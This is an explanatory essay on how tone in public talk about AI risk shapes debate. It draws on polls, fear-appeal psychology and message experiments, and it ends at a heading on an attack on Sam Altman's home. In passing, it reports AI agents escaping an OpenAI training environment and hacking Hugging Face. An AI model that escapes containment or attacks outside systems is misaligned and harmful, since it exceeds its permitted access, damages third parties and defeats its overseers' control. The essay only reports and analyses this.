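# Fear, inevitability and mockery in public talk about AI: where the tone comes from and what it does to debate about AI risk

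## Three tones in public talk about AI

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) covers jobs, schools, copyright, electricity bills, war and human survival. Much of it takes a tone of fear, inevitability or mockery. Fearful speakers say that AI may kill everyone, those who treat it as inevitable say that nobody can stop it, and mocking speakers say that only a "doomer" or a "Luddite" would object. Tone here means a speaker's attitude towards the subject and the audience. The same claim can be made in different tones, as when a doctor gives a diagnosis gravely or with a shrug.

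All three tones were easy to find in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts at length. Psychologists call a message a fear appeal when it describes a threat to its audience in order to persuade them of something. Coxon's posts fit this definition, since they end by urging other researchers to demand different conditions for their work.

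A month later, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, took the tone of inevitability. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said of AI in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published on 8 October. "It's going to evolve." His first sentence expresses fatalism, the attitude that one's own actions make no difference. The second is an inevitability claim, that some AI development will happen whatever people decide. Someone can hold either view without the other, as a truck driver might if he thought that Congress could stop AI tomorrow but that truck drivers have no say in it.

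Mockery appears in Dossier's *The Midterms and AI’s Credibility Problem*, a commentary on the American midterm elections of November 2026. It complains of "constant doomer signaling" and of executives who go on television "whining about their own technology". "Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction. The piece does make an argument, asking why these people keep building AI if the danger is grave, but the word "whining" encourages readers to look down on the executives before weighing any answer.

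### Framing, truth and effect

Tone overlaps with framing, which scholars have studied for longer. Framing means choosing which aspects of a matter to stress, and so which considerations an audience weighs. Most researchers start from the definition in a 1993 article by Robert Entman, which *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) paraphrases as selecting parts of a perceived reality and making them more salient. A reporter covering a new data centre can lead with the power bill, the construction jobs or the contest with China. Every version may be accurate, but readers of each will weigh different things. Sociologists use the word more broadly, for the shared schemas through which groups interpret events. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) works in that tradition and describes "framing contests", in which rival groups promote competing schemas.

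A frame and a tone often appear together, but they don't have to. After the resignation, Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that "right now there's no risk of extinction", and that the worst current models could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon still framed the danger as extinction, caused by future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, but the tone was much calmer than in the post.

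Whether a claim about AI is true is a separate question from how its wording affects listeners. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates that AI has a better than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how quickly the systems improve and whether anyone learns to control them. Experiments on newspaper readers can't settle that, but they can test whether the estimate alarms readers, rouses them or makes them stop paying attention. A warning's accuracy doesn't determine whether it paralyses its audience or leads to sensible precautions.

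People often confuse whether a warning is true with how it should be expressed. Some conclude that a warning must be false because it is frightening, or because frightened customers are good for business. Others assume that if a warning is true, any way of expressing it is acceptable. The journalist Jesse Singal describes another version in *Will AI Kill You?*, "the Weirdo Argument", which discounts worries about AI because many of the people who hold them belong to odd subcultures. Singal replies that this oddness has no bearing on their claims, and discloses a possible bias as a donor to causes associated with effective altruism, a movement that applies quantitative reasoning to charity.

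The separation is not quite complete. How people speak can be evidence of what they believe, and what well-informed people believe is some evidence about the world. If Coxon's alarm is sincere, it is evidence of the mood inside Anthropic. How strong it is as evidence about superintelligence depends on whether people who build AI are good judges of where it leads, and the British magazine Prospect complains that hardly any of the coverage asked whether they are.

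### The camps

Four groups do most of the arguing. One fears that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at a wide range of mental tasks, could escape human control and destroy humanity. Its best-known voices include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. People in this group often speak of existential risk, which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

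Critics who focus on present harms say AI companies are already displacing workers, taking other people's writing and art, burning energy and gathering power. Many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that regulators lose sight of where the real power lies when they build regulation around "a future fantasy".

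Critics use the label "boosters" for people who promote AI and play down its drawbacks. The writer in Dossier claims to be "unapologetically pro-AI" and wants companies to talk about productivity and prosperity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, tells the public not to panic. Singal remarks that few people have a larger financial stake in the public staying calm.

Sceptics of AI's power doubt that the technology is heading where both the boosters and the worried say it is. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *The New York Times* that when AI leaders talk in apocalyptic terms, they are repeating the assumptions of their social circle and have seen no evidence hidden from everyone else. A sceptic can also be a critic of present harms, and Prospect's own article takes both positions. Other combinations look stranger from outside, such as Hubinger's view that AI may well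 kill everyone and his job at a company that builds it.

### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

Warnings of extinction are older than the current systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for them in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking repeated it to large audiences. The warnings reached the centre of politics in 2023. Hinton left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

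Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and it became a bestseller. In July 2026, a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI training environment meant to isolate them from one another and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal recounts that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. Coxon later called it a warning shot.

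Coxon then resigned on 8 September. The posts accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where Coxon had previously worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that the posts drew more than 125 million views, and that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any company stock vested.

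Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied publicly, "Jacob is correct here," and put the risk above 10% within the next decade. But Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and that the danger lay in superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Hubinger also believed that Anthropic was trying its best, though it did not yet have a plan to align such a system. By the next morning, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) carried a summary line in which Hubinger says that Coxon is correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only this line would not learn that the missing plan was for machines that did not yet exist.

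On 9 September Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." By the end of the month OpenAI had held back a new model over safety concerns, several heads of AI companies had joined the calls to slow development, and President Trump was dismissing the warnings as a "hoax".

Coxon's posts add little to the claim in the 2023 statement but differ from it in nearly everything else. The statement gave no date or probability and accused nobody, which helped people with very different views to sign it. Coxon gave a deadline, named two companies and said that colleagues who sounded calm in the press were frightened in private. Two documents are too few to establish whether this contrast reflects a general change of tone or only the difference between a committee's sentence and an angry young man's.

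### Has the tone changed?

Researchers who have studied large amounts of news coverage give a less dramatic picture than the events of September suggest. To test the common complaint that journalists simply hype AI, João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen analysed coverage of it from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found plenty of fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but the recurring pattern was what they call "open-ended technological inevitability". Journalists wrote as though no one could choose whether AI arrived, but its direction was still undecided and governments, companies, experts and citizens were struggling over it.

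Fear was part of that drama too, with all three newspapers comparing AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães still faults journalists despite the absence of plain hype, because in presenting AI as inevitable they "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" and gave too little room to people who wanted to resist it. That is a judgement about what newspapers ought to do, and one can accept the finding without it. "Less hype" here means less than other scholars had assumed, so it is not evidence that hype was falling. We can infer little about television, tabloids, podcasts or social media from three prestigious dailies, and the sample stops three years before Coxon resigned.

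In a study published in October 2026, Anthis and colleagues examined a much wider range of text. They collected English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 that mentioned AI or a related term such as "chatbot" or "autonomous vehicle", and kept 371,312 after filtering. They also collected 1,391,195 posts by verified accounts on Twitter (now X) from January 2018 to April 2023. Software placed each word in a mathematical space, with words used in similar contexts close together, then searched for a limited set of directions from which it could rebuild the rest of the space. The researchers read the cluster of words nearest each direction and gave it a name. The Twitter cluster they named "Existential Risk" included "take_over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe_out".

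Word clusters show what people talk about but not how they reason, so the team also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part in both rounds, for a total of 44 individuals. From the clusters and interviews, the researchers identified three ongoing debates: whether engineers design AI from the top down or let abilities emerge from data, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a colleague, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. On the last question, interviewees tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both.

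All three tones appear in the transcripts well before 2026. One manager said in 2023 that the new way of building systems "scares the heck out of me". Another interviewee expected in 2021 that people would keep building bigger models "whether that's good or bad", and said "It's not for me to judge". In 2023, a third described their reaction to words like "catastrophic": "I switch off completely, you know. I can't take things seriously." That reaction is closer to dismissal than to ridicule, but both come from the same impulse.

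The interviews cannot show how common any of these attitudes is. The researchers recruited interviewees from people attending AI events on LinkedIn; half lived in the United States, 77% were men, and all spoke English. The corpus excludes Twitter posts after April 2023, news after June 2024, and all other social networks. The authors say they draw no strong conclusions about the causes or effects of AI talk.

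Other content analyses differ in the tone they find. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors reviewed 30 earlier studies of AI news and found mostly positive evaluations and an economic framing. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles from a single year of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. However, the abstract notes that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products.

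News coverage of AI may have turned from cheerful to wary, but these results are hard to compare because the studies covered different newspapers and used different coding schemes. An elite American daily could be cautious while other outlets were enthusiastic. Fear of AI is also not new to the news. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's 2017 analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage had already found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside growing hope for its use in medicine. In September 2026, the speakers and the size of their audience clearly changed. Showing that the tone of public talk as a whole also changed would require coding the same outlets in the same way before and after, which none of these projects does.

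### What the public says

Opinion polls measure how concerned the audience is, rather than the tone of what it hears. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Respondents were evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

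A few weeks before that 33% result, on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that could potentially happen, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger without rating it a high risk. Its 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. Polls from the same autumn could therefore be used to portray the public as either terrified or fairly level-headed. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, against 33% for AI agents acting on their own.

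Public opinion on the pace of AI development leaves less room for interpretation. The Associated Press-NORC poll from September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow, the Los Angeles Times reported. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers.

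Much of the unease came before the September warnings. In a May 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American adults, fewer than two in ten expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and more than twice as many expected it to be bad, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*. At the end of September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March. Fear of extinction has grown over a longer period, and unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share of American liberals concerned about it at 42% in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%.

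British attitudes to AI became more negative over the same three years. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI*, report on a June survey of 2,055 adults. Most thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. People can believe this about their daily lives and still think that governments could change the technology's course.

In the most recent of these polls, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in Russia online between 3 and 6 November whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. 18% called them definitely justified, 41% more justified than not, and 31% exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) gives the combined total of the first two figures as "more than 60%", but they add up to 59%. In the American polls, people under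 30 are gloomier about AI than older people, but in Russia only 49% of adults under 30 thought the fears justified, compared with 68% of those over 60.

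## What frightening messages do to their audience

People who warn about AI usually want their audience to act as well as worry. They want a letter to a legislator, a signature, a vote or, in Coxon's case, a refusal by researchers to work under the current terms. Psychologists have long studied whether fear gets people to take such steps. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which American high-school students heard lectures on dental hygiene, some mild and some full of gruesome pictures of decay. The most frightening lecture worried the students most but changed their reported habits least. Other experimenters later found the opposite with other subjects, and for decades no theory explained both sets of results.

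### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992. Witte took from the psychologist Howard Leventhal the idea that a frightened person can try to reduce either the danger or the fear itself, and added an account of when people do each.

In this model, listeners first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to reach them (their susceptibility). If either looks negligible, they stop paying attention and the message has no further effect. If both look high, they become afraid, and the fear motivates them to think about what they could do.

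People then judge efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that a remedy would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be certain that quitting prevents cancer but equally certain that they would fail to quit.

The outcome depends on how the two judgements compare. People who think the remedy is enough to deal with the threat go into what Witte calls danger control, in which they think about the problem and take the recommended step. People who think nothing they can do would be enough go into fear control. They can't remove the cause of their fear, so they manage the fear itself by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. In a questionnaire that Witte later designed for health workers, the worker subtracts a person's threat score from that person's efficacy score. A positive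 result predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control.

A more frightening message can therefore be less effective. Extra threat increases people's motivation only while they believe the remedy will work. Once they stop believing that, it gives them more reason to deny the danger.

An engineer at an AI company might find Coxon's warning credible and know that the company would struggle to replace her. Coxon asks researchers to demand different conditions, which the engineer could do immediately. She perceives both the threat and her own efficacy as high, so Witte's model predicts that she will act.

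A nurse finds the warning just as credible, but the posts include nothing that a nurse could do about it, and she doubts that her own government could restrain companies in California. She therefore perceives high threat and low efficacy. The model predicts that she'll mute the topic or say that people have always predicted the end of the world.

A retired councillor has run a dozen successful petitions and thinks politicians read their post, but he regards chatbots as glorified autocomplete. He feels able to act but sees little threat, so he might sign something if a friend asked, but otherwise has no reason to use his skills. A student who thinks superintelligence is science fiction and politicians never listen ignores the message.

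The nurse needs to know which bill is before Parliament, when the vote is, and whether letters have ever changed such a vote. A campaigner gains little by describing extinction to her more vividly. The councillor needs evidence of the danger, and can work out for himself what to do about it.

The model fits AI less neatly than it fits smoking. Witte designed it with health campaigns in mind, where people can protect themselves by changing their own behaviour. No personal precaution protects anyone from a superintelligence, so what matters is mostly collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can get governments or companies to change course. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that 70% of British adults think even staying away from AI would be difficult or impossible. Faith in collective action is not high either, at least in the United States.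 Before an American experiment on climate politics in 2022 and 2023, only 18% of participants agreed even somewhat that the government responds when groups of citizens push for policy on such issues.

### Evidence from health and climate campaigns

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, is the largest review of fear appeals. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, and it covers 248 independent samples with 27,372 people in total, most of them in health research. It compares the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of people who received a milder message or none. Fear appeals worked modestly, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the typical person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where no effect would give 50%.

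Messages that also told people what to do, and that they could do it, had about twice the effect of messages that didn't. This supports Witte's emphasis on efficacy. But messages without such statements still had a positive average effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. This fits poorly with the part of the model about denial and avoidance. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as a screening, rather than a repeated one.

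Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a less encouraging conclusion in 2013 from a much smaller set of studies. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people actually did, and they found that raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two reviews may disagree less than they seem to. People who read a warning about smoking that offers no advice already know that it's possible to stop, so leaving out the advice doesn't make efficacy low. Most readers of a warning about AI don't already know of a way to reduce the danger, so the smaller review is probably the better guide.

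Climate change is a closer comparison to AI because an individual can do little alone about either. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used the "doom and gloom" style, presenting facts about the damage climate change does. It increased willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any of the others. Writing a letter to a child who would live in the future increased support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6%.

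The researchers also measured action that took effort, by having participants proofread sets of numbers online to earn donations for tree planting (Anthropocene Magazine, *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences*, 2024). None of the 11 interventions made people do more proofreading, and the gloomy message made them do less. This is weak evidence that gloom paralyses people, because proofreading numbers is an odd stand-in for political action and participants who had just worked through an exercise may have been tired. The contrast with sharing still matters for AI, because the creators of an alarming post can see people sharing it and may mistake that for action.

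Later climate experiments mostly point the same way. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter from the future, sometimes signed as the parent's own child. The letters made parents more concerned about future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Some of the interventions were designed to raise response efficacy, the belief that an action will work, but those that stressed the subject's relevance to people the participants knew led to the most sharing. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages did the most to encourage collective action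 in a later large trial.

The best evidence on the other side comes from outside the laboratory. Three researchers worked with the British branch of the protest group Extinction Rebellion to advertise local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that they compared an urgent exhortation with a polite invitation and varied the pictures. Urgent wording with images of climate damage did best. These advertisements told people where to go and when, so the result fits Witte's theory that frightening messages work when people are also told how to act.

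### Fear and hope in articles about AI

Experiments on warnings about AI are few and small by comparison. Johanna Roniger ran one for a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if they escaped control. One focused only on the danger, one stressed promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

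The fearful article raised perceived risk most. Readers rated the risk of extinction on a scale from 1 to 7. The article cut the share who chose "extremely low" to a third of the control group's figure and raised the share who chose "extremely high" from 2% to 9%.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did, and readers of the hopeful article supported it most on average. Roniger attributes their higher support at least partly to their stronger belief that regulation would work and to their finding the article more credible. The more frightened readers felt, the more likely they were to support regulation.

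The fearful article also won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Hopeful feelings reduced support, plausibly because readers who believe researchers have the problem under control have less reason to stop them. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months.

The frightened readers didn't turn against regulation, so these results don't resemble Witte's fear control. But they answered minutes after reading, without having to give anything up, and the question included a remedy. Support for regulation also didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between the three articles. With about 300 people in each group, the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect is around 0.23 standard deviations, which is not much smaller than the average effect of sending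 a fear appeal at all in Tannenbaum's review. The experiment could easily have missed a real but smaller advantage for hope.

Roniger acknowledges other problems, including having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of these dangers, pointed out that each tone had only one article, so something else about the articles might explain the differences.

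A live audience can change its views more than readers of an article do, or at least appear to. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of polls the two men took before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

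The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both times chose the same range as before. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate while none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

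The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a poll that year. The results cover only about half of the roughly 180 people present, and there was no control group, such as a similar audience at a talk by a sceptic. After listening to an hour of argument for one answer, some people may have given it because it seemed expected. Kestin and Soares list most of these limitations, but Soares was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. They also didn't ask the audience whether they intended to do anything.

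### Extinction against nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is a poor choice of danger for campaigners to talk about. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans, four at a time, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

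Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second, and the messages about children performed most evenly. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower the theme's result. This happened to mental health, where readers disliked a line about AI having been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real.

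The method forces people to choose, which stops them from rating everything highly, but some theme must come last even if all six would move people or none would. Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything, and there was no control group that saw no message. In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues noticed that people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the worry with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore hold people's attention without getting as many of them to write to Congress.

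Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. All three explanations come from other fields, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of them affects responses to AI. They also address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and which they accept affected opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the bombing of their own cities.

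Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026. It registered its plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read arguments about one of 11 harms from AI, including surveillance, biased algorithms, job losses and extinction. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the lab reports that arguments about environmental damage made people most willing to act, while those about extinction had the least effect. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action.

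*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, reports an index of people's willingness to act after reading about a harm. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. In its application for funding on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the lab had planned to record both what people said they would do and real steps, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. Neither the lab's article nor the essay explains how the researchers combined the responses into one number.

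A leading score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the most effective argument at 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, a score of 14 means that extinction did far worse than environmental harm, not that 14% of readers were willing to act or that the argument achieved 14% of what it might have. If the differences in raw willingness were small, the scaling would make them look large. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but the essay gives only the overall figure, so we can't tell whether those who read about extinction signed less often.

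The two rankings place extinction similarly but differ on jobs, which came first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one. The environment was not among the six American themes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a theme's rank depends on the others tested. Both organisations have an interest in the results. Trippenbach works for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the lab's article is partly a guide to fighting data centres.

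In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

### Making catastrophe believable

Trippenbach's point about Hiroshima suggests that extinction might work better as a theme if people had seen something like it on a small scale. The opinion-research firm Engagious accidentally found some evidence for this. In July and August 2026, it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened to it.

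The July script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, the full story emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) calls the persuasive effect "sizable". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

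The firm doesn't report scores or the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, the August version admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed some listeners. The finding is best treated as a promising hypothesis. It suggests that extinction is a difficult theme partly because people don't believe it, which evidence can help change, and not entirely because of a fixed human reluctance to think about death.

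In the July sessions, participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may therefore approve of rules meant to stop AI from killing everyone without being persuaded that it might. Some liberals in August doubted that the rules would work because they expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. A more frightening script would not have resolved her doubt, which was about response efficacy.

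### Why worry rarely leads to action

People can believe that a risk exists without worrying about it. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes an American survey in which 22% of adults thought that extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. The essay treats this as a puzzle and argues that at least 22% should worry a lot. But 50 years is a long time, and most people don't dwell even on their own deaths, which are certain. A message can therefore raise someone's estimate of the risk, as Soares's talk did, without changing their daily life.

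People who do worry still need something to do that seems worth the trouble. Opponents of data centres can find this more easily than opponents of superintelligence. In 2021 Meta wanted to build a data centre outside the Dutch town of Zeewolde that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Opponents could focus on a specific company, a scheduled council vote, and state-owned land that Meta needed for the project. They lost the vote in December 2021, but then they helped elect a new council majority, and Parliament's upper house blocked the sale of the land. By July 2022 Meta had given up. Truthout presents the campaign as a model for others, and in Witte's terms every stage gave residents evidence that the remedy could work. Campaigners against superintelligence can't yet point to a similar victory.

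The kind of emotion seems to matter as well. Anger usually has a culprit whom people can pressure, while fear of extinction, as campaigners often present it, has a cause too large or diffuse to confront. The evidence for this is limited, because Social Change Lab randomly assigned people to arguments but not to emotions. Angry people may have been readier to act before reading the arguments.

A change of mind doesn't reliably produce a change in behaviour either. When researchers had chatbots argue with nearly 15,000 people for various causes, the conversations raised the share who signed real petitions by almost 20 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. A campaigner who tests messages only by what people say they believe could therefore pick the wrong one.

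*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* extends its argument to activism. The largest protest by PauseAI, an international group that wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching takes most of a day and signing a petition only a minute. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the London march also brought together people worried about safety, labour, art and democracy, so it was not purely about extinction.

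There is a good case for warning about extinction anyway. Averages hide the few people whom a message affects strongly, and small movements depend on those few. Trippenbach and colleagues say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger led people like themselves to act. Legislators are also a different audience from the public. The entrepreneur concedes in the essay that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the danger of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures.

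A campaign about AI's use of water and electricity may win rules on only those issues, leaving the risk of catastrophe, if it is real, unaddressed. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that safety tests and audits introduced to protect children from chatbots would later help prevent catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns could achieve only age limits and content warnings, and experiments on messages can't determine which will happen.

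### Do the older results still hold?

All of these AI experiments took place before Coxon resigned, and even the earlier trend in public concern is unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey as part of their evidence that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%. The LessWrong essay cites the same foundation as showing a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two findings can't both be right about the same question, and differences in wording probably explain the gap.

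Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, roughly 14 times the level before the summer. This is the best evidence against the view that talk of extinction never mobilises anyone. Still, only one person volunteered for every 180,000 or so views of Coxon's posts. A frightening message can transform a small organisation even if nearly all of its audience is unmoved, so the surge is compatible with a low average score in an experiment.

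The theme rankings are the results most likely to be out of date. People judged "extinction" in October 2025 and March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack made it concrete and before a researcher from a leading company said on the news that colleagues were afraid. If the theme did badly partly because people didn't believe it, it should do better now. It might still not overtake jobs or the environment, because those have become more pressing too. In the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, twice as many Americans saw a high risk of many jobs being lost as saw a high risk of extinction.

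Decades of research on many dangers support the importance of efficacy, and a single alarming autumn is unlikely to have overturned that finding. The events of September fit it well enough. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's posts, so frightened people had somewhere to go. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, joined Pull the Plug, a newer British group. That autumn she filmed two others unfurling a banner at an industry dinner. She said she wanted to show people that they needn't feel powerless, because "it's easy to fall into a spiral that it's too late".

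## Whether talk of apocalypse encourages violence

In April 2026, five months before Coxon's posts, a 20-year-old Texan who expected AI to end humanity allegedly tried to kill the head of OpenAI. Several commentators blamed the people who had been warning of extinction. Their accusation concerns the very few listeners who might respond to such warnings with violence, and has little to do with how the warnings affect ordinary audiences.

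### The attack on Sam Altman's home

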